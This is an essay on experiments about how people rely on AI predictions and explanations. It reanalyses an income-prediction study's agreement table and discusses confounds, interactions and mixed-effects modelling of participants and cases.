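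The theorem also covers only explanations that come from the model alone. Chacha Chen and colleagues, who ran the income-prediction study, suggest adding information about errors, for example that a detector of fake reviews is right 90% of the time when it relies on the word "Chicago". Another option is to show people similar cases with their true answers. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 26 participants, who thought aloud as they worked. When participants saw two similar examples from the training data, with the model's predictions and the true labels, they and the model together did better than either alone. When they saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, they did no better than they had without AI. The quantitative part of the study was small and exploratory,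 but the theorem would lead one to expect an advantage for explanations that contain true answers.

The theorem is about a single case, so it leaves open what people might learn about a model over many cases. It also sets an upper limit on what a perfectly rational person could gain, and doesn't predict how real people will behave. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mostly leaves out psychological biases.

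Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result about a very different person. Their ideal agent knows exactly how the features of a case relate to the truth, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If R is the agent's expected performance with the information in brackets, then

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

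The explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, so it can't contain any information the agent doesn't already have. If the agent can see all of the model's inputs, even the prediction is redundant.

An explanation therefore can't help an alien who knows nothing about the task or an agent who knows everything about it. It can help people who know something relevant but don't extract all the information they could from the features. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people perform worse than an ideal agent.

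### What counts as an intuition

Chen and colleagues focus on two types of intuition. Intuitions about relevance concern which features should matter. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and highlights race, a judge may distrust the prediction because race shouldn't be a factor. Intuitions about mechanism concern how a feature should matter. Most people would expect education to make reoffending less likely, so a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is highly educated has probably gone wrong.

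Such intuitions can easily fail, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Chen and colleagues first cite "Chicago" as a word people would recognise as irrelevant to whether a hotel review is fake, then explain that it is a useful clue in a well-known dataset. The fake reviews were all about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who rejected predictions because they relied on "Chicago" would reject some correct ones.

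People can also overrule a model without using its explanation. Chen, Liao and colleagues identified three reasons why their participants overruled the model. Some thought that the features highlighted in the explanation were poor evidence. The other two reasons did not depend on what the explanation highlighted: some participants had a strong intuition about the answer, and some thought that AI handles that kind of case badly.

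### Eight kinds of case

Chen and colleagues recruited 242 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 136 people in the regular group saw the real feature names, while the 106 in the anonymised group saw only "feature A" and "feature B". The typical participant finished in a little over three minutes.

The researchers assumed two intuitions about income. The relevance intuition is that education matters more than age, and the mechanism intuition is that income rises with both. They imagined a participant called Alice who holds both intuitions. Alice answers "above" for a young person with a master's degree and "below" for an older person who left education after middle school, because she gives more weight to education than to age.

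All the cases belonged to one of these two types, because the features have to point in opposite directions for their relative importance to matter. The young people had master's degrees and were 23 to 26 years old, and the older people had a middle-school education and were 46 to 49. Combining the two types with both possible predictions and both features that the explanation could highlight gives eight categories:

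| Category | Profile | Prediction | Highlighted feature | Fits relevance intuition? | Fits mechanism intuition? | Prediction matches Alice's own answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Master's, young | Above | Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Middle school, older | Below | Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Master's, young | Below | Age | No | Yes | No |
| D | Middle school, older | Above | Age | No | Yes | No |
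| E | Master's, young | Below | Education | Yes | No | No |
| F | Middle school, older | Above | Education | Yes | No | No |
| G | Master's, young | Above | Age | No | No | Yes |
| H | Middle school, older | Below | Age | No | No | Yes |

In category C, for example, the model predicts a low income for a young person with a master's degree and highlights age. This fits the mechanism intuition, since young people tend to earn less, but Alice thinks the model should have given the degree more weight. In category G, the model predicts a high income for a similar person and again highlights age. Alice agrees with the prediction, but the reason makes no sense to her, because youth should lower income.

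Each participant judged one case from each category, in random order. To find out who thought like Alice, the researchers first asked the regular group how education and age relate to income and which of the two better indicates it. Only 70 of the 136 held both assumed intuitions.

### The reported results

Chen and colleagues had four hypotheses, and the data were consistent with all of them. The first, which they called "over-reliance without intuition", was that the anonymised group would agree with the model more often than the regular group. On average, the anonymised group agreed with the model 70.64% of the time and the regular group 54.32% of the time (t = 7.29, p < 0.001).

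The other three hypotheses concerned the regular group. They predicted that people would agree most in categories A and B, where the explanation fits both intuitions. The tests for these hypotheses compare each person's answers in different categories, so differences between people can't produce the gaps. Chen and colleagues ran at least two of the three tests only on the 70 people who held the assumed intuitions. They probably did the same for the third, since the figure for A and B is identical throughout:

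| Categories | Prediction compared with Alice's own answer | Highlighted feature | Agreement rate | Test against A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Same | Education | 90.71% | |
| G and H | Same | Age | 83.57% | t = 2.44, p = 0.017 |
| C and D | Opposite | Age | 25.00% | t = 14.25, p < 0.001 |
| E and F | Opposite | Education | 22.14% | t = 15.01, p < 0.001 |

These figures come from the text of the paper. An appendix table that breaks agreement down by category contains an error, discussed in the next section.

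### Which gaps are about the explanation

Agreement was about 66 percentage points lower in C and D than in A and B, and about 69 points lower in E and F. The predictions in these lower-agreement categories also conflict with the answers that people like Alice would have given anyway, so the gaps are not strong evidence that people reject predictions when the explanation conflicts with their intuitions. If Alice sees a 24-year-old with a master's degree, she will probably answer "above" and disagree with a prediction of "below", whichever feature the model highlights.

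Chen and colleagues warn that both gaps could appear even if participants ignored the explanations completely, so neither gap can establish that a mismatch with intuition causes disagreement. The gaps may only reflect how often participants' own answers matched the AI's, and the one-step design did not collect the first answers that could settle this.

Comparing A and B with G and H avoids this problem. Both pairs use the same four profiles with the same predictions, and only the highlighted feature differs. Alice's own answer matches the prediction for all four profiles, so the two agreement rates should be about equal if people ignored the explanations. The 7.14-point difference is therefore the study's best evidence that explanations affected people's answers.

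The effect is small. If the 70 people who thought like Alice each judged two cases per pair, it amounts to a net change in 10 of 140 decisions. The explanation in G and H was about as bad as this type can be, since it gave youth as the reason for a high income and greater age as the reason for a low one. More than four in five answers still agreed with the model, presumably because people had reached the same answer for their own reasons.

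The comparison can't show which of the two intuitions was responsible. There are only two features, and they always point in opposite directions, so changing the highlighted feature while keeping the prediction fixed changes the fit with both intuitions at once. The explanations in A and B fit both intuitions, and those in G and H fit neither. To separate the intuitions, the researchers would have needed a third feature, or explanations that also showed whether a feature had pushed the prediction up or down.

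C and D can also be compared with E and F, because these pairs share the same profiles and predictions. Agreement was 25.00% when the model highlighted age and 22.14% when it highlighted education, so the choice of explanation seems to have mattered little when the prediction contradicted people's own answer. Chen and colleagues reported no test of this difference. In both comparisons, agreement was higher with the explanation that fitted the mechanism intuition. This might mean that people care more about whether a reason supports the prediction than about whether it is the most important one, but a gap of less than 3 points is weak evidence for that.

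The experiment also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the lower agreement in G and H could mean that odd explanations put people off, that sensible explanations in A and B won some people over, or both. Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect of giving it to people. Measuring that effect requires some people who don't receive the explanation and a score for each decision, which depends on the correct answer.

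### Was it over-reliance?

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so to measure it a researcher has to know which advice was wrong. The published list of cases gives each person's education, age, predicted income and highlighted feature, but not their true income. Chen and colleagues invented the profiles and predictions, so there may have been no true incomes to report. The consent form offered participants 5 cents for each decision and 1 cent more for each correct guess, which implies that the researchers had some way to score the answers. But participants could have earned at most 48 cents for eight decisions under that scheme, and the paper reports a payment of $0.60, so it is unclear whether the researchers used it.

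The same agreement rates are consistent with very different outcomes. Suppose the true incomes always matched Alice's expectations. The model would then be right in categories A, B, G and H and wrong in the other four, and accepting its predictions in those four would be over-reliance. But since the model would be right exactly half the time, agreeing more often across all categories would leave accuracy unchanged. If the model was instead right in every case, neither group over-relied on it, and the regular group made more mistakes because it rejected more predictions.

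Chen, Liao and colleagues had better grounds for claims about over-reliance in their think-aloud study, which also included an income-prediction task. They knew which predictions were wrong, and they compared people's decisions with their performance without AI. Feature-based explanations led people in that study to accept more of the wrong predictions.

The theory gives another reason to doubt the label. According to the proof of Theorem 2, a person with no intuitions about a task does best to follow the model. If anonymising the features removed people's intuitions, and the model was right more often than not, the anonymised group should have accepted all eight predictions. They accepted about 71%, so by that standard they followed the model too little.

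"Over-reliance" here could simply mean agreement without good grounds. Someone who accepts a prediction about "feature A" cannot check it, which could be dangerous if the model is poor. This concern is reasonable, but it is about whether people should follow the model, and the experiment gave participants almost no information about that. Both groups read that the AI was not perfect and that the explanation would hopefully help them identify its mistakes, although the theory implies that it could not help the anonymised group do this.

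The experiment also does not test the theorem, because the theorem is about whether people's beliefs match the truth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as an example of how to apply their framework.

### Why the two groups are hard to compare

The main result may show only that people agree with a model more often when they can't tell what its features mean. The difference of about 16 points is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups differed in more than the names of the features.

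The two groups read different descriptions of the model. The regular group read that it used "education, age, and many other factors". The anonymised group read that a neural network combined these inputs into features A and B, which the model then used for its prediction. This description may have made the model sound more sophisticated, which would probably raise agreement in the anonymised group. It also implied that participants could see everything the final prediction was based on. The regular group had reason to think the model used information they didn't have, which could raise their agreement instead, so the net effect is hard to guess.

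Only the regular group answered the questions about education, age and income, which may have prompted them to apply their beliefs to the cases that followed. Someone who has just said that education matters more than age might be quicker to reject a prediction that relies on age. If so, part of the difference between the groups comes from the questionnaire. The researchers could have checked this by moving the questions to the end for half of the regular group, although answers given after the task might reflect what people had seen during it.

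The two groups also didn't divide neatly into people with intuitions and people without them. Nearly half of the regular group (66 people) didn't hold the intuitions the researchers had assumed. Some may have believed that age matters more, and so found an explanation that highlights age sensible. People in the anonymised group could still guess that a high value of an unnamed feature means a high income. Chen and colleagues say only that these participants should have "limited intuitions", especially about relevance.

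The choice of cases also affects the comparison. In half of the categories, the prediction is the opposite of what someone like Alice would answer, which lowers the regular group's average. In the other half, people who thought like her agreed 90.71% and 83.57% of the time, more often than the anonymised group did on average. With fewer conflicting predictions, the regular group's average would have been higher, and the two groups might have agreed equally often, or the regular group more often.

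It is also uncertain whether participants were randomly assigned to the regular or the anonymised version. Chen and colleagues mention randomising only the order of the cases and which of two sets of cases each participant saw. The two sets differed slightly in the ages of the people described. The unequal group sizes, which they attribute to a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs), are compatible with random assignment. A larger regular group would make sense if they expected some of its members not to hold the assumed intuitions.

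But the researchers could also have recruited the two groups separately, perhaps on different days. The groups might then have differed in age, education or familiarity with AI, any of which could affect how readily people follow a model. Without random assignment, the difference between 70.64% and 54.32% is an association between the version people saw and how often they agreed, and it may have other causes. The comparison of A and B with G and H doesn't have this weakness, because the same people judged all of those cases.

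## What does that experiment's agreement table show when its figures are checked?

The appendix to the income-prediction paper breaks agreement down by category. Chen and colleagues printed these figures for the eight categories described in the previous section (the averages in the last row are calculated from the others):

| Category | Anonymised group | Regular group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40.75% | 85.71% |
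| B | 45.26% | 95.71% |
| C | 41.41% | 32.86% |
| D | 39.31% | 17.14% |
| E | 47.25% | 28.57% |
| F | 48.70% | 15.71% |
| G | 48.45% | 74.29% |
| H | 48.70% | 92.86% |
| Average | 45.0% | 55.4% |

The text of the paper gives the anonymised group's average as 70.64%, but that group's column in the table averages only 45.0%. If the table is right, people who saw "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often than people who saw the real feature names, which is the opposite of the paper's main finding.

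The anonymised column is also implausible on its own. Every entry is below 50%, which would mean that people who couldn't tell what the features meant preferred the opposite of the model's prediction in all eight categories.

### Standard deviations in place of rates

According to one draft of the paper, the anonymised column averages over 106 participants, each of whom judged one case per category. Each agreement rate in this column must therefore be a whole number of people divided by 106. If 43 people agree, the rate is 40.57%, and if 44 do, it is 41.51%. No number of people gives the 40.75% printed for category A, and the other seven entries are impossible for the same reason.

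All eight are possible standard deviations, however. Suppose that k out of n people agree, and score each agreement as 1 and each disagreement as 0. The mean score is the agreement rate, p = k ÷ n. Each 1 is a distance of 1 − p from the mean and each 0 is a distance of p, so the squared distances add up to

k(1 − p)² + (n − k)p² = np(1 − p)

The sample standard deviation is the square root of this sum divided by n − 1. For 106 people, that is

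standard deviation = √[(106/105) × p(1 − p)]

If 86 people agreed in category D, p is 0.8113 and the standard deviation is 39.31%, exactly as printed. The other entries also match to two decimal places, with counts of 84 for A, 76 for B, 83 for C, 71 for E, 66 for F, 67 for G and 66 for H. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 22 of the roughly 1,000 two-decimal percentages between 39% and 49% are possible standard deviations for 106 yes-or-no answers.

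A standard deviation alone can't distinguish a rate from its mirror image, because p(1 − p) is the same for 86 agreements out of 106 as for 20. But only the higher counts fit the average published in the text. They add up to 599 agreements in 848 decisions, or 70.64%. Replacing any of them with its mirror image would lower the total by at least 26 and the average to 67.6% or less.

The likely cause is a copying mistake, since statistics software often prints means and standard deviations side by side. The mistake is easy to miss because the standard deviation of yes-or-no answers is never much above 50%, so it can look like an agreement rate. The mistake also reverses the order of the categories, because the standard deviation shrinks as agreement rises from 50% towards 100%. Category D, for example, has the highest agreement but the lowest entry in the column.

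This explanation comes from our own calculation, and we know of no public confirmation from Chen and colleagues. As of October 2024, the latest version of their preprint was from 1 May 2023 and still had the error in the table. The journal article's entry in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, doesn't mention a correction, and neither did first author Chacha Chen's publications page in May 2026. Anyone citing the table from the journal's PDF should first check whether that copy has the error.

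### The 70 people in the regular column

The regular column does contain agreement rates, but only for the 70 people in the group who held both assumed intuitions. Each of the eight entries corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70. The counts for categories A to H are 60, 67, 23, 12, 20, 11, 52 and 65, which add up to 310 agreements in 560 decisions, or 55.36%.

The 54.32% in the text is for all 136 people in the regular group, who agreed with the model in 591 of 1,088 decisions. Subtracting the 70 people who held the assumed intuitions leaves 66 who didn't. They agreed in 281 of 528 decisions, or 53.2%, which is slightly less often than the 70 did. This suggests that the assumed intuitions were not the main reason the regular group's average was low. It doesn't contradict the hypothesis that people agree more when they lack intuitions, because these 66 could still read the feature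 names and may have had other beliefs about income.

The two columns describe a selected group and an unselected one, so the people in them aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues selected the 70 by their answers to a questionnaire that the anonymised group never saw, so nobody knows which of the 106 would have given the same answers. About half would have if they were like the regular group.

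### Two large gaps in opposite directions

The table looks very different when the standard deviations are converted back to rates. The third column again refers to Alice, the imagined participant who holds both intuitions. The gap is the regular group's rate minus the anonymised group's.

| Category | Highlighted feature | Prediction matches Alice's own answer? | Regular (70 people) | Anonymised (106 people) | Gap in points |
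|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Education | Yes | 85.7% | 79.2% | +6.5 |
| B | Education | Yes | 95.7% | 71.7% | +24.0 |
| G | Age | Yes | 74.3% | 63.2% | +11.1 |
| H | Age | Yes | 92.9% | 62.3% | +30.6 |
| C | Age | No | 32.9% | 78.3% | −45.4 |
| D | Age | No | 17.1% | 81.1% | −64.0 |
| E | Education | No | 28.6% | 67.0% | −38.4 |
| F | Education | No | 15.7% | 62.3% | −46.5 |

When the prediction matched the answer Alice would give, the regular participants agreed with it 87.1% of the time and the anonymised participants 69.1%, a gap of +18.0 points. When the prediction contradicted Alice's answer, the rates were 23.6% and 72.2%, a gap of −48.6 points. The two gaps average −15.3 points, close to the difference that Chen and colleagues reported for the full groups.

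The anonymised participants, who couldn't interpret the features, agreed with the model more often on average, but the regular participants agreed more often in half of the categories (A, B, G and H). The anonymised participants agreed about 70% of the time whether or not the prediction was sensible by Alice's standards, while the regular participants accepted most of the sensible predictions and rejected most of the others.

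Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Each person's four answers within each half of the table are probably similar, which makes the averages less precise than they would be with the same number of independent answers. But even in the worst case, where each person gave the same response to all four cases, the gaps would be about 3 and 7 standard errors from zero.

### What an even mix of cases measures

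Half of the experiment's predictions matched Alice's answer and half contradicted it, so each type of profile appeared equally often with predictions of "above" and "below". Someone who ignored the model and always gave the same answer for the same type of profile would therefore agree with it exactly half of the time, whatever they believed about income.

An average above 50% then shows how far the predictions moved people's answers. The 70 regular participants gave Alice's answer 87.1% of the time when the model predicted it and 76.4% of the time when the model predicted the opposite. The prediction thus shifted their answers by 10.7 points. For the anonymised participants, the same two figures are 69.1% and 27.8%, a shift of 41.3 points. With an even mix and two possible answers,

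shift in answers = 2 × agreement rate − 1

which gives 10.7 points for a rate of 55.36% and 41.3 points for a rate of 70.64%.

The comparison therefore shows a difference in influence, though not over-reliance. The model's predictions had about four times as much effect on people who saw anonymous features as on the 70 people with the assumed intuitions. This result is more informative than the agreement rates suggest, because 55% sounds like moderate reliance even though those 70 people mostly decided for themselves.

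A researcher can calculate this shift without asking for people's first answers, but only by controlling the predictions so that each type of profile gets both equally often. A real model's predictions would rarely be balanced this way, so the average would also reflect overlap.

### How the category mix changes the result

A group's average is a weighted average of its rates in the different categories. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of cases in each category, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the group's agreement rates in them, then

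group average = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

where m is the number of categories and the shares add up to 1. If two groups see the same mix, the difference between their averages is the weighted average of their gaps in the individual categories. When the gaps all have the same sign, the mix can change the size of the difference but not its direction. When the signs differ, as they do here, a change in the mix can reverse the result.

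Let q be the share of cases in which the prediction matches Alice's answer. Then

regular average = 87.1% × q + 23.6% × (1 − q)

anonymised average = 69.1% × q + 72.2% × (1 − q)

| Share of matching cases (q) | Regular | Anonymised | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39.5% | 71.4% | −31.9 |
| 50% (the experiment) | 55.4% | 70.6% | −15.3 |
| 75% | 71.3% | 69.9% | +1.4 |
| 90% | 80.8% | 69.4% | +11.4 |

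The two groups' average agreement rates are equal when about 73% of predictions match Alice's answer. Above that share, the regular participants agree with the model more often than the anonymised participants, and a researcher would report the opposite of the published finding even though each group's responses to each type of case were the same. The anonymised average hardly changes with the share because the anonymised participants agreed with the model about equally often on both types of case.

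A share of 73% would not be unusual. In the 10 datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people's judgments matched the AI's in about 67% of cases. With that mix, the gap here would be about 4 points instead of 15. Chen and colleagues also left out profiles in which education and age suggest the same prediction, such as a 48-year-old with a master's degree. A reasonably accurate model would probably make the predictions people expect for most of those profiles, so including them would raise the share of matches.

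The exact point at which the averages are equal also depends on the explanations. It would be 78% if the study had used only categories A to D, where the explanation fits the mechanism intuition, and 67% if it had used only categories E to H.

These calculations assume that the agreement rate for each type of case stays the same when the mix changes. That may be wrong, because people form an impression of a model as they use it. Participants who knew what the features meant saw a prediction they would probably find strange in half of the trials. With fewer strange predictions, they might have trusted the model more and accepted a larger share of them. Their average agreement rate would then rise faster than the formula implies, and the groups would be equal at a share below 73%. But strange predictions could also be more noticeable when they are rare, which would have the opposite effect.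 Running the experiment with different mixes would test this.

### Averages that cancel within one group

Averaging can hide a pattern within a single group too. The following table sorts the 70 regular participants' decisions by whether the explanation fitted each of the two intuitions:

| | Fits mechanism intuition | Doesn't fit mechanism intuition | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits relevance intuition | 90.7% (A, B) | 22.1% (E, F) | 56.4% |
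| Doesn't fit relevance intuition | 25.0% (C, D) | 83.6% (G, H) | 54.3% |
| Column average | 57.9% | 52.9% | 55.4% |

The agreement rates inside the table range from 22% to 91%, but the row averages differ by only about 2 points and the column averages by 5. A researcher who looked only at the row averages might conclude that people don't care whether the model highlights the feature they think is more important.

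The averages cancel because of how Chen and colleagues built the cases. The prediction matches Alice's answer when an explanation fits both intuitions or neither, and contradicts it when the explanation fits only one. Every row and column therefore combines one pair of categories that people mostly accepted with one that they mostly rejected.

The researchers avoided this problem by comparing A and B with each of the other pairs instead of comparing whole rows or columns. But only two comparisons between pairs keep the prediction the same: A and B with G and H (a difference of 7.1 points), and C and D with E and F (2.9 points). These differences average to the 5-point difference between the columns, which is therefore a fair estimate of how much it mattered whether the highlighted feature fitted the prediction. It gives almost no information about how people responded to predictions they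 disagreed with.

### The intuition that anonymity didn't remove

Participants in the anonymised condition saw only numbers, such as 0.85 for feature A and 0.13 for feature B, with one feature highlighted. The recovered rates also show that they responded to whether the highlighted number fitted the prediction (a high number with "above" or a low number with "below"). They agreed with the model 77.6% of the time when it did and 63.7% of the time when it didn't. If the answers were independent of one another, this 13.9-point difference would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero.

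So the participants probably assumed that a high value of an unknown feature meant a high income. This could be a belief about income or a general habit of matching high numbers with high outcomes. Chen and colleagues use "intuition" only for beliefs relevant to the task, so a general habit might not count under their definition. Either way, the explanation affected what participants did, and the experiment did not fully create the "no intuition" state the theory describes.

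These participants agreed at almost the same rate whether the model highlighted feature A (education), at 70.0%, or feature B (age), at 71.2%. Chen and colleagues expected this. Anonymity seems to have removed the relevance intuition and left some version of the mechanism intuition in place.

The fit between the highlighted feature and the prediction apparently mattered more to the anonymised participants (13.9 points) than to the regular ones (5.0 points). This may be because people who could read "master's degree" had a better basis for their answers and paid less attention to the highlighting. But the difference between the two effects is only about twice its standard error, again assuming independence, so it needs a proper test.

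### An effect that depends on the profile

Regular participants' agreement fell 7.1 points from A and B to G and H, and most of that drop came from the profiles of young people with master's degrees. For those profiles, 60 of the 70 participants accepted a prediction of "above" when the model highlighted education, and 52 did when it highlighted age, a drop of 11.4 points. For profiles of older people with a middle-school education, 67 accepted a prediction of "below" when the model highlighted education, and 65 did when it highlighted age, a drop of 2.9 points.

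One reason may be that agreement in the second comparison was already above 90%, which left little room for an effect. People also seem to have been surer about these profiles. Across all predictions and explanations, they answered "below" for 88.9% of the profiles with a middle-school education and "above" for 74.6% of those with a master's degree. An odd explanation may matter more when someone is undecided.

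The published t value puts an upper limit on how many people the explanation affected. Each participant's difference is the number of categories A and B they agreed with minus the number of categories G and H they agreed with. These differences add up to 10 across the 70 people. The reported t of 2.44 is possible only if the squares of the differences add up to 18, since the nearest alternatives, 16 and 20, would give t values of 2.60 and 2.30. At most 18 people can therefore have a difference other than zero. The other 52 or more agreed with the model equally often whether or not the explanation made sense.

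### What only the raw data could show

The table gives only total counts, which aren't enough to determine whether the 11.4-point difference for master's profiles is statistically significant. That depends on how many people changed their answer in each direction. If eight people rejected the prediction only when the model highlighted age, and nobody did the reverse, a simple sign test would give p = 0.008. If 17 people changed in that direction and 9 in the other, the totals would be the same but p would be 0.17. For the middle-school profiles, no combination of individual answers that fits the totals would make the difference significant.

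With the raw data, readers could also properly test the 13.9-point effect in the anonymised group and whether it was larger than the effect in the regular group. They could see how the other 66 regular participants responded to each category, and include everyone in the comparison instead of a selected 70. Because the exit survey asked about age, gender and education, they could also check whether the two groups differed in ways that might explain part of the gap.

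## How should a difference in average agreement between groups be read?

When one group agrees with a model more often than another group does, the explanation is only one possible cause. The people in the groups may have differed, the cases may have been unusual, or the gap may be due to chance. Even if the explanation did affect agreement, it may have done so only for some cases or some people.

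### What else differed between the groups

Suppose that people who have used AI before agree with a model 80% of the time and everyone else agrees 60% of the time, whatever explanation they see. If 70% of one group and 30% of another have used AI, the first group will agree 74% of the time and the second 66%. The 8-point gap will come entirely from the groups' different experience with AI, even if they saw different explanations.

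Random assignment prevents this kind of gap, except by chance, which can produce a large gap in small groups. Random assignment doesn't help if the researcher also gives the groups different instructions or questions, as happened in the income-prediction study.

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), Chae, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 179 people to six groups of about 30. Everyone judged the same four loan applications with predictions from the same model, but three groups were told the model was 96% accurate and the other three that it was 63% accurate. In each set of three, one group saw which features had influenced the prediction most (feature importance), one saw an if-then rule, and one saw what change to the application would have led to a different prediction (a counterfactual explanation). Participants decided once after seeing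 only the prediction, then again after seeing the explanation.

Among people who read that the model was 96% accurate, those given counterfactual explanations agreed with it on an average of 3.41 of the four cases in their final answers, and those given feature importance on 2.90. About four fifths of that 0.51 gap was there before they saw any explanation, when the two groups agreed with the model on 3.59 and 3.17 cases. The researchers had treated both groups identically up to that point, so the earlier gap must be due to chance (it is about 1.7 standard errors). If the study had recorded only final answers, readers could have mistaken the whole gap for an effect of the explanations.

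Comparing each person's answers before and after the explanation removes most of this problem, but people may change their answers just because they were asked twice. Chae and colleagues had no group that answered twice without an explanation, so their data can show whether one style of explanation changed answers more than another, but not how much any style changed them by itself.

Randomly assigned groups can also stop being comparable when people drop out. The researchers collected 222 responses and excluded 43 that were incomplete or took less than five minutes. If a confusing explanation had driven more people out of one group, those who stayed in it would have been unusually patient. The final groups were about equal in size, which is reassuring, but papers should report how many people each group lost.

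### Whether the difference varies by category

An interaction exists when the effect of one factor depends on another, for example when an explanation raises agreement more in one instance category than in another. In this invented experiment, the explanation has a larger effect on cases where it conflicts with intuition:

| | Fits intuition | Conflicts with intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without explanation | 80% | 40% |
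| Agreement with explanation | 90% | 60% |
| Effect of the explanation | +10 points | +20 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, or 10 points. In the income-prediction study, the gaps between groups were +18.0 and −48.6 points, so the interaction was 66.6 points.

To establish an interaction, a researcher has to test this difference directly. A common mistake is to test each effect separately, find that one is significant and the other is not, and conclude that the explanation works only in the first category. Gelman (2005) gives an example with two effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is no larger than its standard error. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Gelman and Stern (2006) developed the point in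 "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' is not Itself Statistically Significant".

The same problem arises when the p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares p = 0.2, which most people would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would call very strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

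The loan study contains an example of this mistake. After seeing feature importance, people who had read that the model was 63% accurate agreed with it on an average of 0.26 fewer cases (p = 0.043), and those who had read that it was 96% accurate agreed on 0.28 fewer (p = 0.187). The second drop was slightly larger, though only the first was statistically significant. The printed means imply that each group's total fell by exactly eight agreements, and the p-values differ because individual changes varied more in one group than in the other. Chae and colleagues nevertheless concluded that feature importance may reduce agreement when stated accuracy is low, and that explanations have little influence when it is high.

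The opposite mistake is to overlook an interaction because neither effect is significant. With counterfactual explanations, agreement fell by 0.19 cases when stated accuracy was high (p = 0.259) and rose by 0.32 when it was low (p = 0.086). The difference between these effects is 0.51 cases, or about 2.1 standard errors when calculated from the published effect sizes (p of about 0.04). Combining the two groups hides this difference, because the combined effect is a rise of only 0.09 cases. Still, the evidence for an interaction is weak, because this is the only p-value of 0.04 among three such comparisons, one for each explanation style.

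The figures for the low-accuracy counterfactual group also contain an error or an omission. According to the paper, the model was right on two of the four cases and wrong on two. In their final decisions, people in this group agreed with the model on an average of 3.48 cases. By the limits on accuracy derived earlier, they could have made at most 2.52 correct decisions on average, but the printed mean is 2.84. Either a printed mean is wrong or the group saw a different mix of cases. This group provides the strongest support for the study's main finding, that counterfactual explanations improve decisions, so that finding needs checking against the raw answers too.

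### Whether the result would hold for other cases

A t-test on participants' agreement rates shows whether a difference is likely to appear again with new people judging the same cases, but not whether it would appear with new cases.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. The first states that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. An analysis that ignores differences between individual words supports only the first title, though most researchers would prefer the second. Similarly, an experiment with four loan applications may show that an explanation raises agreement on those four without showing whether it does so for loan applications in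 general.

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark drew attention to the problem of ignoring the sampling of items in 1973. In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a summary of his research, he writes that this leads to claims that are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

Suppose an explanation changes agreement by +20, +16, +2 and −6 points on four loan applications, an average of +8. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error across participants would be about 2 points at most, and a t-test would give strong evidence of an effect. But the four effects vary so much that the average effect on similar applications could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to +27 points.

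Recruiting more people would not narrow that range. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* shows that when everyone judges the same few cases, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which may be low. Westfall and colleagues found in simulations that ignoring variation between stimuli exaggerates effects more as participants are added and less as stimuli are added. When that variation was moderate, accounting for it reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

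How much an unusual case affects a difference in average agreement depends on what is being compared. When two groups judge the same cases, a case that everyone finds easy raises both averages and cancels out of the difference, so the only remaining problem is that the explanation's effect may vary from case to case. When a researcher compares two categories, an unusual case raises or lowers only one average. The income-prediction study had only two versions of each category, so its comparisons between categories rest on very few cases.

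#### A model with both people and cases

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) proposed a general solution, analysing individual responses with a mixed-effects model, which contains both fixed and random effects. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) explains that fixed effects are for variables whose particular values interest the researcher, such as the type of explanation, while random effects are for influences on the data about which the researcher has no specific prediction, such as who happened to take part.

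For yes-or-no outcomes like agreement, the usual choice is a logistic model, which works with odds. If people agree 80% of the time, the odds of agreement are 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Let p be the probability that a particular participant agrees with the model on a particular case. Let G be 1 if the participant sees the explanation and 0 if not, and let K be 1 if the case is in the conflicting category and 0 if it is in the fitting one. Then

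log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁G + β₂K + β₃GK + (u₀ + u₁K) + (v₀ + v₁G)

The β terms are the fixed effects. β₁ is the effect of the explanation on fitting cases, β₂ is the difference between the categories without an explanation, and β₃ is the interaction, which is how much the explanation's effect differs between the categories. The u terms describe each participant, with u₀ for their general tendency to agree and u₁ for how strongly they respond to the category. The v terms describe each case, with v₀ for how readily people agree on it and v₁ for how far the explanation's effect on it departs from the average effect. The model treats the u and v values as random draws from populations of people and cases, and estimates how much they vary.

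Researchers often include u₀ and v₀ but leave out u₁ and v₁. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) showed that leaving them out can greatly increase the rate of false positives. In the example with four loan applications, v₁ is the term that matters, because it captures the spread from −6 to +20.

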